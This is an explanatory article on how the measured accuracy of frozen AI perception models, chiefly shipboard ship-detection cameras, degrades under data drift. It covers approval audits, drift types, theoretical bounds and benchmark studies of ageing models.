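# Drift and re-audit of frozen AI perception models

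## What a frozen perception model is and what its approval test shows

A perception model is a program that turns sensor data, like a camera image, into a description of what is there, such as a ship, a stop sign or a tumour. Most are neural networks, whose output depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers adjust the weights by training the network on examples. A frozen model is a trained model whose weights no longer change. Given the same image, software and hardware, it will produce the same output in ten years as it does today.

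An authority may want to test, or audit, a model before it goes into service if its errors could injure people. The audit takes place at one point in time, but the model is then used for years on ships, vehicles or patients that slowly come to differ from those in the test. Engineers call this change drift. A re-audit assesses an approved component again, and much of the difficulty is knowing when one is due.

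One worked example comes from shipping, where the Fraunhofer Center for Maritime Logistics and Services (CML), a research institute in Hamburg, developed an audit procedure for AI on ships in 2021 and 2022 with Germany's Federal Maritime and Hydrographic Agency (BSH). *VerifAI*, the resulting study by Koch, Stach and colleagues (English edition 2024), found that no existing European approval procedure fitted such systems and proposed one. The researchers say that their proposal does not represent the BSH's views. They also reviewed 18 products from 16 companies. All 18 used an ordinary colour camera, for which the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, had no performance standard.

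### From image to boxes

The camera in the study's example produces 15 images a second, each 2592 by 1944 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, one image is a list of about 15 million numbers. An object detector turns that list into a much shorter list of detections. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) describes each detection as a box around the supposed object, a class label such as "ship", and a score for the model's confidence in the label.

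A detector usually produces more boxes than users want, many with low scores. The operator or manufacturer therefore sets a threshold, say 0.5, and the system discards every box that scores below it. A higher threshold discards more boxes around waves, buoys and reflections, but also more around real ships.

To score a detector, an evaluator needs the right answers, usually boxes that people have drawn by hand. The evaluator compares predicted and true boxes by their intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A common rule counts a prediction as a hit if the label is right and the IoU is at least 0.5. Suppose a ship's true box is 100 pixels wide and 40 high, and a correctly labeled predicted box of the same size is 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 3,200 pixels and together cover 4,800, so the IoU is 0.67 and the prediction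 is a hit. If the box is 40 pixels too far to the right, the IoU drops to 0.43, and the evaluator counts both a false alarm and a missed ship. A second box on a ship that already has one also counts as a false alarm, according to *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023).

Evaluators calculate the usual measures from these counts. Recall is the number of detected ships divided by the number of ships present, and the miss rate is one minus recall. Precision is the share of detections that are real ships. The false-positive rate is harder to define because it requires a count of correct rejections, which are the things the model was right not to report. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) points out that any image contains infinitely many boxes that a detector should not report, so evaluators normally leave correct rejections out. They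 can count them only if they score whole images or an agreed list of objects.

### What training does and what freezing fixes

Developers train a detector on pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each x is an image and each y contains its correct boxes and labels. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, assume that some unknown function f links images to correct answers. The aim of training is to find a function h that approximates f. A loss function measures how far the output of h is from y, and the training program adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. Nobody writes a definition of a ship. Developers hope that h also works on images outside the training set. Koch and colleagues note that this requires training images with roughly the same statistical make-up as the images the model will process in use.

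Freezing a model fixes h, so the same image always gets the same answer. Recall can still change, because it is an average over many images and depends on the population they come from as well as on the model. Koch and colleagues call a frozen model deterministic and reproducible, and add that its expected performance does not change over time. For recall, that is guaranteed only while the population stays the same, as they acknowledge when they discuss drift.

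The result also depends on things outside the weights. Lowering the threshold setting from 0.5 to 0.3 changes both the miss rate and the number of false alarms. Changing the camera, or the software that resizes the image or corrects its brightness before the detector receives it, can also change both. An approval that named only the weights would still allow all of these to change.

Koch and colleagues admit only frozen models to their approval procedure, excluding those that go on learning at sea. A model that keeps learning may perform differently after certification, which in their view would make the certificate meaningless. If the weights changed every night, a ship would no longer be running the model that the authority tested, and two ships with the same certificate would soon carry different models. Paterson and colleagues likewise concentrate on models whose training ends before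 deployment.

A frozen model cannot correct itself. If it misses a new kind of vessel, it will keep missing it until the manufacturer supplies a new version, which someone then has to assess. Under IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, systems should be able to adapt to changing environments and should allow for updates. A frozen model can adapt only through updates. The Code took effect on 1 July 2026 and is voluntary for now; Lloyd's Register's *MSC 111 summary report* gives 1 January 2032 as the expected date for a mandatory version. On balance, the preference for frozen models seems right for anyone who has to sign a certificate, but it leaves noticing change entirely to people.

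### The bearing sensor and its preliminary audit

Koch and colleagues use the example of a fictitious camera-based bearing sensor that finds ships in the image and displays the direction of each one on a screen on the bridge. According to its data sheet, the sensor recognizes 95% of all ships, with less than 5% faulty detection of non-ship objects, as long as the operating requirements are met. The requirements are daylight, clear visibility (no precipitation, fog, spray or dust), a roll angle of at most 5° and a pitch angle of at most 3°. The data sheet lists cargo ships as the only identifiable ship type.

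The audit treats the product as a black box. The authority uses its inputs and outputs to judge whether it works, without examining how. The manufacturer therefore does not have to disclose its technology, and the authority can use one procedure for many kinds of model. The manufacturer must pass every step, and a product that fails any step goes back for rework.

In the preliminary audit, the authority first checks that the product is an AI system, then that the manufacturer has divided it into modules whose inputs lead unambiguously to outputs. The bearing sensor has two modules. The ship recognition component takes in the camera images and outputs a list of boxes. The bearing component takes in the images and the boxes, converts each box into a direction in degrees, and sends the result to the screen and other equipment. The auditor can therefore test each module by itself, but the bearing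 component still depends on ship recognition, because a ship without a box gets no bearing and a misplaced box gives a wrong bearing. Averaged over the camera's 122° field of view, an error of 40 pixels shifts the bearing by about two degrees.

The third step concerns the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which a component is meant to work. For ship recognition, the data sheet supplies most of the ODD. The manufacturer must define a range for every input and state which inputs the component must not process. The component should produce no output outside its ODD. IMO has since included a similar provision in the MASS Code, under which a system should be able to detect whether its current state meets its ODD.

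Some departures from the component's domain are easy to detect. For example, a motion sensor can detect that the ship is rolling by more than 5°. Ship type is harder. A fishing boat ahead is outside the domain of a component meant for cargo ships, but unless radar or a radio transponder reveals the boat, the only part of the product that could detect it is the component that should be switched off. The data sheet also doesn't specify whether an auditor should score the boat as a ship or as a false alarm if the component marks it.

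The ODD comes from the car industry. Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021), in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, adopted it because guidelines for autonomous ships tied approval to a ship's specific operations and area, so moving to new waters or changing owners could require a costly new approval. Most ships, however, will have people who supervise them and can take over, so the operational envelope adds these people to the description of technical conditions. In research with the University of Warwick, the classification society Lloyd's Register describes the envelope as the ODD extended by system configurations, transitions between states, and the division of tasks between people and automation.

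In the MASS Code, the envelope applies to the whole ship and includes the ODDs of its individual systems. If fog puts the bearing sensor outside its ODD, a ship with working radar and an officer on watch may still be inside its envelope. IMO calls this a degraded state. The ship must enter a fallback state, which its designers have defined beforehand, only when it leaves the envelope.

In the last step of the preliminary audit, the manufacturer proposes metrics and success criteria, and the authority reviews them. If a standard exists for similar components, the manufacturer's criteria must be at least as strict as that standard. The data sheet for the bearing component gives no accuracy, so Koch and colleagues suggest that the auditor assume a sensible value and compare the component's bearings with those from another device.

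### The main audit and its numbers

The main audit begins with a check against existing regulations, which for the bearing sensor mostly concern its data format and screen display. The authority then obtains test data that match the manufacturer's description but that the manufacturer did not use in development. *VerifAI*, a shorter 2024 journal article with the same title by Stach, Koch and colleagues, explains that testing the model on data used to train it would distort the result in its favour. The authority feeds the test data into the component, compares the outputs with the right answers across the whole ODD, and checks that the component stays inactive outside it. If the component passes, the authority sets the conditions for a re-audit.

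Koch and colleagues illustrate the metrics for ship recognition with a confusion matrix, a table that compares the model's outputs with the correct ones. Both the product and the numbers are fictitious.

| | Model reports a ship | Model reports no ship |
|---|---|---|
| Ship nearby | 980 | 4 |
| No ship nearby | 1 | 265 |

Recall is 980 / (980 + 4) = 99.6%, so the miss rate is 0.4%. The false-positive rate is 1 / (1 + 265), or just under 0.4%. The success criteria are 95% of ships detected and at most 5% of non-ships taken for ships, and the component meets both by a wide margin. It could have missed 49 of the 984 ships, about twelve times as many as it did, and raised 13 false alarms in the 266 cases without a ship, and still passed. An authority that records only "passed" would be unable to notice later that the miss rate had risen from 0.4% to 4%.

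Sampling error is a minor worry at this size. If the 984 ships were drawn randomly and independently from all the ships the ODD covers, a 95% confidence interval for recall would run from about 99.0% to 99.9%. The interval depends on that assumption, and an auditor can't tell from the matrix whether the four missed ships were different vessels in different light or the same type at the same hour.

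It is also unclear whether the matrix counts images or objects. The 265 correct rejections make sense if each one is an image without a ship, and Koch and colleagues define the expected output for each image as no box if no ship of sufficient size is visible, and otherwise one box for each ship. But then an image with three ships, two of them detected, has no obvious place in the table. The data sheet refers to non-ship objects, which would mean counting buoys and rocks. It also doesn't state what size is sufficient, and a detector's recall can depend heavily on whether the evaluator includes ships that are a few pixels wide on the horizon. An authority would have to settle all of this before the test and use the same definitions in any later test for the results to be comparable.

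At 15 images a second, the camera delivers 900 a minute, so a component that only just met the 5% criterion would raise false alarms in 45 images for every minute of empty sea. Even the false-alarm rate in the matrix would give about three a minute. These false alarms would probably come in runs, because neighbouring images are almost identical. For the same reason, a frozen model that misses a ship in one image will probably miss it in the next, so fifteen attempts a second improve the chance of detection much less than fifteen independent attempts would.

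Paterson and colleagues show how to derive a criterion from a danger. For a self-driving car's stop-sign detector, they start from an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, set for instance by comparison with a careful human driver. They then consider how many images of each sign the car needs to respond, and how far away the sign must be for the car to brake comfortably. They conclude that the detector must find the sign in 95% of the images in which one stands within 80 metres on the car's path, with a false detection in fewer than 1% of images. The bearing sensor's 95% has much less support. It is the manufacturer's own claim, with no distance specified and no analysis of the consequences of missing a ship.

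### What a pass establishes

A pass means that this version of the component, with this threshold and this type of camera, detected at least 95% of the ships and raised false alarms on at most 5% of the non-ships in one test set. The authority assembled that set at one time from one description of the domain. Any broader claim is an inference. For example, expecting the same performance on next month's voyage assumes that the voyage will supply images much like those in the test. Safety engineers accept this limit as normal. Paterson and colleagues write that a safety argument holds only as long as its stated context and assumptions hold.

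The images a frozen model receives can change while its stated context stays the same. The bearing sensor's ODD consists of words and a few numbers: daylight, clear visibility, cargo ships, 5° and 3°. The test data were one sample of what those words covered in the year of the audit. A cargo ship of a design first built after that year, seen at noon in good weather, meets every condition, but the test contained no image of it.

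## How a changed environment changes the results of an unchanged model

The new cargo ship at noon illustrates why an authority that repeats its test five years later may measure a lower recall, even though the model's function h is fixed. Recall depends on the population of images as well as on h, and that population changes over time.

Let Pₜ(x, y) be the probability, in period t, that the camera delivers image x and that y is the correct answer to it. Let ℓ(h(x), y) be the loss, for instance 1 if the model's output is wrong and 0 if it is right. The expected error in period t is

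Rₜ(h) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from Pₜ.

Freezing the model means that h has no subscript t. P still has one, so R has one too.

Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of ships against open water and 5% of ships against container cranes. If 10% of ships appear in front of cranes, the overall miss rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%. If the port then opens a new terminal and that share rises to 50%, the miss rate rises to 2.55%, more than four times as high.

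Machine learning normally assumes that the data distribution Pₜ does not change over time. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2024), Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at the car supplier Bosch list the failure of this assumption among fourteen safety concerns about neural networks in self-driving cars. They point out that some causes, such as the change from summer to winter, act within months, while others, such as ageing sensors and changing fashions, act over years.

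### Covariate, label and concept shift

There are two ways to split Pₜ(x, y) into factors:

Pₜ(x, y) = Pₜ(x) · Pₜ(y | x)

Pₜ(x, y) = Pₜ(y) · Pₜ(x | y)

Pₜ(x) is how often each image occurs, and Pₜ(y | x) is the probability of each answer given the image. Pₜ(y) is how often each answer occurs, and Pₜ(x | y) describes what things with a given answer look like. Each of the usual kinds of drift is a change in one of these factors.

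In covariate shift, Pₜ(x) changes while Pₜ(y | x) stays the same. For example, since the new container terminal opened, the camera has delivered images of ships in front of cranes five times as often, but the correct label for these images is still "ship".

In label shift, Pₜ(y) changes while Pₜ(x | y) stays the same. Suppose a ship with the bearing sensor moves from a crowded strait to the open ocean, where only 1 image in 100 contains another vessel. Ships and empty water each look as they did before. Recall stays at 99.6% because it is calculated only from images with ships, and the false-positive rate stays just under 0.4% because it is calculated only from images without them. Precision falls because it also depends on the proportion of images that contain ships. In the fictitious audit of the bearing sensor, 984 of 1,250 cases contained a ship, and 980 of the 981 alarms were right.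 Among 10,000 images from the open ocean, the same component would find nearly all of the 100 ships and raise about 37 false alarms, so more than a quarter of its alarms would be wrong. An officer who gets used to so many false alarms may start to ignore the screen.

Label shift also changes how likely an unclear image is to contain a ship. Suppose a grey smudge on the horizon appears in 2% of images with a ship and 1% of images without one. If half of all images contain a ship, an image with the smudge has a 67% chance of containing one. If only one image in ten contains a ship, that chance drops to 18%. The same threshold may therefore suit the strait but be a poor choice for the ocean.

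Concept shift means that the right answer for a given image changes. The audit of the bearing sensor depends on which ships count as large enough. If the authority lowers the minimum size from 20 metres to 10, many images that used to need no box now need one, and measured recall can drop immediately even though nothing at sea has changed. Adel, Bilson and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology*, describe work on ship detection at Britain's National Physical Laboratory and note that the user's requirements decide how fine the classes must be. The user may only need to tell ships from buoys, or may also need the types and sizes of ships. The right answers can therefore change when an old component has a new use.

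Whether a change is called covariate shift or label shift depends partly on the labels. An increase in fishing boats in a harbour is covariate shift if the only label is "ship", and label shift if fishing boats have their own label. Real changes also tend to occur together. Adel and colleagues, for example, expect vessel types, lighting and image quality all to differ between images from the Antarctic and images from warm waters. Distinguishing the kinds of drift is still useful because they are detected differently. Someone can spot many covariate shifts by comparing old and new images without knowing what is in them, but this comparison can't reveal that "ship" has been redefined.

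### New objects and ageing cameras

When only frequencies change, the authority can calculate the new overall miss rate from the old results if it recorded separate rates for open water and for cranes. It combines those rates with the new shares, as in the harbour example. It cannot do this when a kind of object appears that was absent from the audit, because it has no miss rate for that object.

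Abrecht and colleagues use the example of electric scooters, which nobody foresaw when developers assembled many existing data sets. A detector trained on those sets would generally label a person on a scooter as a pedestrian. The label is nearly right, but a car that predicts the person will move at walking pace may brake too late.

An unfamiliar object does not always cause an error. In another of their examples, a car meets a new kind of road sign that orders drivers to stop. If the model mistakes it for a different sign that also means stop, the car stops harmlessly. They argue that a network may well handle an image unlike any in its training, but that a steady supply of them makes errors more likely. Similarly, it would do no harm if the bearing sensor put a box marked "ship" around an unfamiliar vessel.

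The camera can also change while the scene stays the same. Sensors age and salt dries on lenses, so the same ship at the same distance produces a different input x, perhaps with less contrast. The bearing sensor's operating requirements exclude spray, and its installation notes specify a camera with nothing visibly obscuring the lens. A camera whose lens has a film of salt too thin for anyone on deck to see meets both conditions. Replacing the camera with one of another make changes all images at once.

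Some mismatches exist from the first day, so they are not drift. Koch and colleagues expect that an authority testing the first products of a kind will have no suitable images and will have to generate them. They show samples from DALL-E 2, a 2022 image generator. If generated ships are easier to detect than real ones, recall at sea will be below the audit figure from the start. An authority that first measured recall at sea in year three could mistake this gap for a decline.

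### Drift inside the operational design domain

The component should switch off when the conditions in its ODD no longer hold, but this protects only against changes that those conditions cover. The bearing sensor's ODD has no condition on hull shape, deck load or the presence of sails.

Leaving the ODD differs from drift within it. Let D be the set of situations that meet the ODD. The component leaves its ODD when the current situation is not in D, for example when fog comes down. Drift within the ODD means that Pₜ(x | D), the distribution of images from situations in D, has changed from P₀(x | D), the distribution at the time of the audit. A sensor can sometimes detect an exit from the ODD quickly, as when a motion sensor establishes in one second that the ship is rolling too much. A single image is rarely enough to establish drift, because drift is a change in how often each kind of image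 occurs.

The time a component spends outside its ODD and its recall within the ODD can change independently. If the owner moves a ship from the Mediterranean to a foggy route in the North Sea, the component will spend more hours outside its ODD and should be inactive more often, but its recall on clear days need not change. If the component instead encounters a bulk carrier with new sails on a clear day, its recall may fall even though it is within its ODD, so it stays active and the crew gets no warning.

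Koch and colleagues ask the authority to check that the manufacturer's description of the data uses the same variables as the ODD, and then to collect test images according to that description. This keeps the two documents consistent, but a property missing from the ODD can also be missing from the plan for the test set. Ships with sails, for example, would appear among the 984 in the audit only by chance.

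A more detailed ODD would help a little. A manufacturer could exclude ships with sails, but the component would have to recognize such a ship in order to switch itself off, which was already the difficulty with fishing boats. The list would also contain only what its author thought of. Abrecht and colleagues consider it practically impossible to determine all the relevant properties of the world, and at the level of pixels the number of combinations is practically infinite. They therefore want developers to record data in many real situations, so that the data include details nobody specified. That works for details that exist at the time of recording. For later ones, it might be more useful to state the year of the test images in the ODD, so that readers can at least see how old the description is.

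### How ships are changing

Shipowners are fitting sails to cargo ships again to save fuel. A rotor sail is a tall cylinder that spins in the wind and produces thrust. A wing sail is a rigid upright wing, and some ships use suction sails or kites instead. *Wind-Assisted Shipping Gains Ground as Airbus RoRo Adds Rotor Sails* (Schuler, 2026) describes the *Spirit of Toulouse*, a 168-metre ship for aircraft parts with six rotors, each 35 metres tall and 5 metres across. Two sister ships will get the same equipment, and all three will sail between Europe and North America.

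The new equipment would change the image a detector receives most at short range, where a missed detection leaves the least time to react. The bearing sensor's 10 mm lens and 122° field of view imply about 12.5 pixels per degree straight ahead, if the lens keeps straight lines straight. Seen from the side at 500 metres, the *Spirit of Toulouse* would be about 240 pixels long, with rotors 50 pixels tall and 7 wide. At two nautical miles, the ship would be 33 pixels long and each rotor 7 pixels tall and 1 wide.

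The number of such ships is growing quickly. In May 2022, 21 large commercial ships used wind propulsion. By June 2026, more than 100 did, with over 230 devices between them, according to Marine Link's *Wind-Powered Cargo Ships Pass the 100-Vessel Milestone* (2026). The total included 37 tankers, 24 bulk carriers, 24 roll-on/roll-off ships and ferries, and 19 general cargo ships. Six ships ran mainly on wind. That breakdown lists no container ships, but PortNews' *Global fleet of wind-assisted ships tops 100* reports that Maersk has chosen a rotor sail supplier for one that carries the equivalent of 8,700 standard containers.

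ENGINE's *WAPS-equipped vessels show growth in 2025* (2025) gives the International Windship Association's count for June 2025 as 70 ships, so the number grew by about 50% over the following year. Average annual growth since 2022 is about the same, so Marine Link overstates it in describing the number as roughly doubling each year. The association expects some 200 ships by mid-2027, as Sea and Job reports, but at the past rate there would be about 155.

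According to Marine Link (2025), the classification society DNV counted 52 wind-assisted ships in January 2025 and found that 75% of them were older ships that had been retrofitted. A tanker that appeared in a detector's training images could therefore reappear with sails, under the same name and with the same ship type in its radio transponder. Some vessels also look different from day to day. Schuler mentions the *Berge Meru*, a bulk carrier whose four rotors fold down.

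The world merchant fleet has on the order of 100,000 ships, so 100 ships are about 0.1% of it. But a detector on one vessel does not encounter a representative sample of that fleet. If a harbour ferry passes the same rotor ship and nine other vessels every morning, rotor ships make up 10% of the vessels it passes.

Uncrewed designs and unusual deck loads can also change a ship's outline. A cargo ship without a crew needs no bridge or cabins, so it can lack the tall block that makes many cargo ships easy to recognize from a distance. The products that Koch and colleagues reviewed already included fully autonomous container ships. On an ordinary ship, wind-turbine blades stacked on the deck can hide much of the tall block.

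The fleet figures come from the trade press, an industry association and a classification society. They count ships and do not measure detector performance. A large pale sail against the sky might even make a ship easier to find. A given detector's recall on such ships is unknown until someone tests it on images of them.

### What an overall recall figure can hide

The following calculation is an illustration with an assumed number. Take the bearing sensor's recall of 99.6% on familiar ships, and suppose that its recall on some new type of ship is 70%. If the new type makes up a share w of all encounters, overall recall is

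recall = (1 − w) × 99.6% + w × 70%.

| Share of new type (w) | Overall recall | Share of all missed ships that are of the new type |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 7% |
| 1% | 99.3% | 43% |
| 5% | 98.1% | 80% |
| 10% | 96.6% | 89% |
| 15.5% | 95.0% | 93% |
| 20% | 93.7% | 95% |

The component can miss three in ten ships of the new type and still meet its 95% criterion until that type reaches about 15.5% of encounters. If the authority repeated its test with 984 ships when the share was 5%, about 49 ships would be of the new type, and the component would miss about 15 of them. Including familiar ships, it would miss 18 or 19 in total, while the criterion allows 49 misses.

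For other values, the component fails when the new type's share of ships reaches (r − c) / (r − n), where r is recall on familiar ships, c is the criterion and n is recall on the new type. A component that missed every ship of the new type would pass until that share reached 4.6%. With 90% recall on the new type, it would pass until the share reached 48%. High initial recall on familiar ships also makes the problem harder to notice. If that recall had been 96% instead of 99.6%, the component would have failed when the same new type reached a share of 3.8%.

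The new type makes up 1% of ships, so a 30% miss rate on it adds only 0.3 percentage points to the overall miss rate. People aboard those ships still face the 30% rate at every encounter. The expected number of accidents would depend on the total number of misses if every missed ship were equally dangerous, but some misses are more dangerous than others. Abrecht and colleagues treat risk as exposure multiplied by severity, so a rare event with severe consequences can matter as much as a common mild one. They conclude that average performance on a test set is not enough for safety and that evaluators should also examine separate slices of the data.

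The effect of 70% recall at sea depends on how the misses are distributed across ships and images. If the detector finds each ship of the new type in seven out of ten images, the box around the ship flickers, but at 15 images a second the officer would still see it. If the detector finds the same seven out of ten ships in every image, the other three never appear on the screen. A test that pools images gives 70% in both cases. When the misses have a systematic cause, such as an unfamiliar outline, the second pattern seems at least as likely as the first.

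### From a missed ship to a missing bearing

For each ship that ship recognition detects, the bearing component writes a number above the ship on the screen and adds an entry to a data stream for other equipment, as a radar does for its targets. A missed ship gets neither, so the output is the same as for empty water.

Abrecht and colleagues describe such chains using the terms of ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard for dangers that arise even though nothing is broken. For the bearing sensor, the chain begins with a gap in the training images, which leaves the model with a weakness. A ship with wing sails then appears and triggers the weakness. The model draws no box around the ship, and the officer, or an autopilot that relies on the data stream, fails to give way. The hazard depends on this last step, because the missing box has no further effect if the officer sees the ship through the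 window or on radar.

A separate test of the bearing component would not reveal this problem, because the component estimates bearings only for ships whose boxes it receives. If it gives an accurate bearing for 99% of those ships, the whole product gives an accurate bearing for 0.70 × 0.99, or about 69%, of ships of the new type. Koch and colleagues want the bearing component's ODD to take account of the limits of ship recognition. Those limits include nothing about sails, so the bearing component's ODD can have the same omission.

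A misplaced box can count as a miss in the recall figure whether or not the bearing taken from it is correct. Suppose a ship's hull and decks rise 25 metres above the water and its rotors another 35. If the detector boxes only the hull and decks, at their full length, the box covers 25 of 60 metres in height, so the IoU is 0.42 and the evaluator counts a miss. The bearing is still correct because the box is centred on the ship from left to right. If the detector boxes only the rear quarter of the *Spirit of Toulouse* at 500 metres, the IoU is at most 0.25, which also counts as a miss, but the bearing component receives the box and reports a direction about 7° off, which could mislead the officer.

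### A mathematical limit on the loss

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived upper limits on a model's error when it moves from one population to another. Their results apply to yes-or-no answers. They can therefore cover the question of whether an image contains a ship, but not the placing of boxes. With the audit as the old population and period t as the new one, their first theorem is

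Rₜ(h) ≤ R₀(h) + d₁(P₀, Pₜ) + a.

R₀(h) is the error at the time of the audit. The term d₁ is twice the largest difference between the two populations in the probability of any set of images. The last term, a, is the average disagreement between the old right answers and the new ones. In *Lecture 2*, Tian (2024) discusses a closely related bound, using the label "covariate shift" for the counterpart of d₁ and "posterior drift", which corresponds to concept shift, for the counterpart of a.

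The mixture example shows how loose the limit is. Suppose 5% of ships are now of a new type that could not have occurred in the audit. Images of that type had probability 0 then and have probability 5% now, so d₁ is 10%. The right answers have not changed, so a is zero. By the theorem, the error is at most 0.4% + 10% = 10.4%. The actual error in the example is 1.9%, and even a detector that missed every ship of the new type would have an error of only 5.4%. An auditor with a 5% criterion cannot tell from a limit of 10.4% whether the detector meets it.

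That calculation also assumed that the auditor knew the mixture. In practice the auditor has only samples of images, and Ben-David and colleagues point out that nobody can estimate d₁ accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. The value of d₁ also includes differences that are irrelevant to the detector. If a new camera gave every image a slight green tint, d₁ could approach its maximum of 2, which would put the limit above 100% even if the detector worked as well as before.

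Their second theorem replaces d₁ with a smaller quantity. Let H be the set of all functions that the training program could have produced by choosing different weights. The theorem takes pairs of functions from H and asks how often the two disagree in each population. The divergence d̂ is twice the largest difference it finds between samples of the two populations. With probability at least 1 − δ,

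Rₜ(h) ≤ R₀(h) + ½ d̂ + 4√[(2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m] + λ.

Here m is the number of images sampled from each population, and v is the VC dimension of H, a measure of how many different patterns its functions can fit. The square-root term allows for the chance that the samples are unrepresentative. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error on the two populations that any single function in H can achieve, so a large λ means that no function in H does well on both.

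This version is appealing because d̂ requires no labelled images. Ben-David and colleagues show how to compute a divergence of this kind by training a second classifier to tell old images from new ones. The divergence is 0 if the best such classifier does no better than guessing, and 2 if it is always right. But finding the best classifier is computationally intractable for most sets of functions, so they approximate it. A classifier that falls short of the best gives too low a divergence, and the guarantee no longer holds.

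The square-root term is a bigger problem. With a VC dimension of one million, which is modest for a network with millions of weights, a δ of 5%, and a million images from each population, the term comes to about 21, even though an error rate can never exceed 1. An auditor would need about 350 billion images from each population to bring it down to 0.05. The bearing sensor's camera would have to record day and night for more than 700 years to supply one of the two sets, and its images would still not meet the theorem's requirement that they be independent of each other.

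Nobody can calculate λ without correct answers for the new images, and users of the bound usually assume that it is small. This assumption is reasonable for ships with sails, since a network trained on both old and new ships could probably recognize both. It fails for concept shift. If the authority redefines "ship" and the traffic stays the same, old and new images are indistinguishable and the true divergence is 0, but the error can still rise sharply, with λ accounting for the whole increase.

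The bound is more useful as a warning about the limits of comparing images. A large divergence allows for a large loss of recall, but it may come from a harmless green tint. A small divergence is reassuring only if there are other grounds to believe that the correct answers are unchanged. Measuring how much recall has fallen requires labeling images from the later period and counting the misses.

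## What measurements show about frozen models over time

Counting a model's misses in a later period requires dated images. Researchers usually train a model on images from an existing archive up to a cutoff year, fix its weights, and score it on later years and, for comparison, on older images kept out of training. Most of the archives contain school portraits, satellite images or X-rays, but they still give an idea of how much accuracy a fixed model can lose and what the loss depends on.

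### School portraits and satellite images

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) collects five dated data sets, two of which consist of images. One of the image sets has 33,431 portraits from American high-school yearbooks between 1930 and 2013, each reduced to 32 by 32 grey pixels. A model trained on portraits from before 1970 to predict the student's recorded gender was right on 97.99% of held-out portraits from the same years but only 79.50% of later ones.

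The decline was uneven. Models did better on portraits from 1991–1996 than on those from 1981–1986, perhaps because some older styles had returned. Someone who tested such a model in the early 1980s and again ten years later would have concluded that it was improving.

The other image task is to recognize 62 types of land use, such as airports and housing, in satellite images. A model trained on images from 2002 to 2015 had an accuracy of 58.07% on held-out images from those years and an average of 54.07% on images from 2016 and 2017. In the worse of the two test years, its accuracy was 46.00%. If the average gives both years equal weight, as the formula in *Wild-Time* does, accuracy in the other year was about 62%, higher than on the held-out images from 2002 to 2015. In *WILDS* (2020), the earlier benchmark that supplied the satellite data, models trained on images from 2002 to 2013 also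 did worse on later images, especially those from 2017.

Yao and colleagues trained each model three times, starting from different random weights. For the portraits, the standard deviation in accuracy between runs was 1.4 percentage points on the old years and 6.2 points on the later ones. Models with the same design and training images can therefore be almost equally accurate at approval but differ much more on later images. The researchers also tried 13 training methods, several meant to make models robust to change, and none was consistently better than ordinary training.

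These losses are probably larger than is typical, because the researchers included a data set in the benchmark only if performance dropped substantially between the training and test years. Part of the satellite loss may also be due to location rather than time, since the *WILDS* training and test sets that the researchers started from cover different places.

### How much of the loss comes from age

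A model can also do worse on later images because those images are harder for any model. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, separate this effect from the model's age with a simple ratio. Let A(t, τ) be the accuracy on period τ of a model trained on period t. Then

g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ)

is the old model's accuracy as a share of what a model trained on the later period would achieve. If g is 1, the old model does as well as a new one.

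They applied this to the yearbook portraits. Around 1970, one of their models was right on 99% of portraits from its own period and 77% of later ones, and the average ratio was about 90%. A model trained on the later portraits would have reached only about 77 / 0.9, or 86%. By this estimate, 13 points of the 22-point drop came from harder portraits and 9 from the model's age. Iovine and colleagues also plotted the portraits by visual features and found that those of male and female students increasingly overlapped after the mid-1960s.

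Why the detector misses a ship makes no difference to a ship's crew, but it matters to the manufacturer, because retraining on recent images would recover 9 of those points but not the other 13. The ratio is also unsuitable as a pass mark. If ships become so hard to recognize that a new detector finds 70% of them and the old one 68%, the ratio is 97%, yet both detectors fall far short of a 95% detection criterion.

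*WILDS* separates the two effects in another way, by comparing two models on the same later images. One model was trained on satellite images from 2002–2013, and the other on the same number of images, half of them from the later period. If the second model does better, the difficulty of the later images can't fully explain the first model's drop in accuracy.

*Tracking Adaptation Time* (Iovine et al.) reports that a satellite-image model trained up to a given year maintained acceptable performance for about five years on average. That figure may be too lenient for planning, because performance counted as acceptable if the ratio g was at least 0.6. Newly trained models were right on only about 32% of images, so an old one could be right on about 20% and still pass. For the bearing sensor's detector, a ratio of 0.6 would mean finding about 60% of ships.

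The test also followed each model for only six years, and four of the ten were still above the threshold at the end. A second measure, meant to give the time until the decline became statistically evident, averaged 6.4 years. Eight of the ten models had not reached that point within the six years, and the researchers recorded each of these as 7 years, so the average mostly reflects the length of the test.

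### Whether pretrained models lose less

Many developers now build a vision model by taking an encoder, a large network that someone else has trained on a huge and varied collection of images, and adding a small final layer for their own task. Such an encoder might depend less on the details of one period than a model trained from scratch.

Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, tested this on the yearbook portraits, in colour format but again at 32 by 32 pixels. They trained 12 networks from scratch and trained a final layer on top of nine frozen pretrained encoders. They repeated the training for many cutoff years, using all portraits up to each cutoff, and averaged the results over all later periods.

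The convolutional networks, which recognise faces by combining small local patterns, were the most accurate at first and lost the most accuracy. One of them fell from 92.8% to about 79%. The pretrained encoders started lower and lost between 7.9 and 10.4 percentage points. DINOv3, which was trained on images without labels, lost the least of these encoders. A very simple network with no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours lost the least of all the models, falling 7.1 points from 69.3% to about 62%.

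Comparing the two networks by percentage points of accuracy lost is misleading, because the simple network had less to lose. It started 19 points above the 50% expected from guessing and lost 36% of that margin. The convolutional network lost 32% of a much larger margin and was still 17 points more accurate than the simple network on later portraits. An authority that chose the model with the smallest drop in points would have approved the less accurate one.

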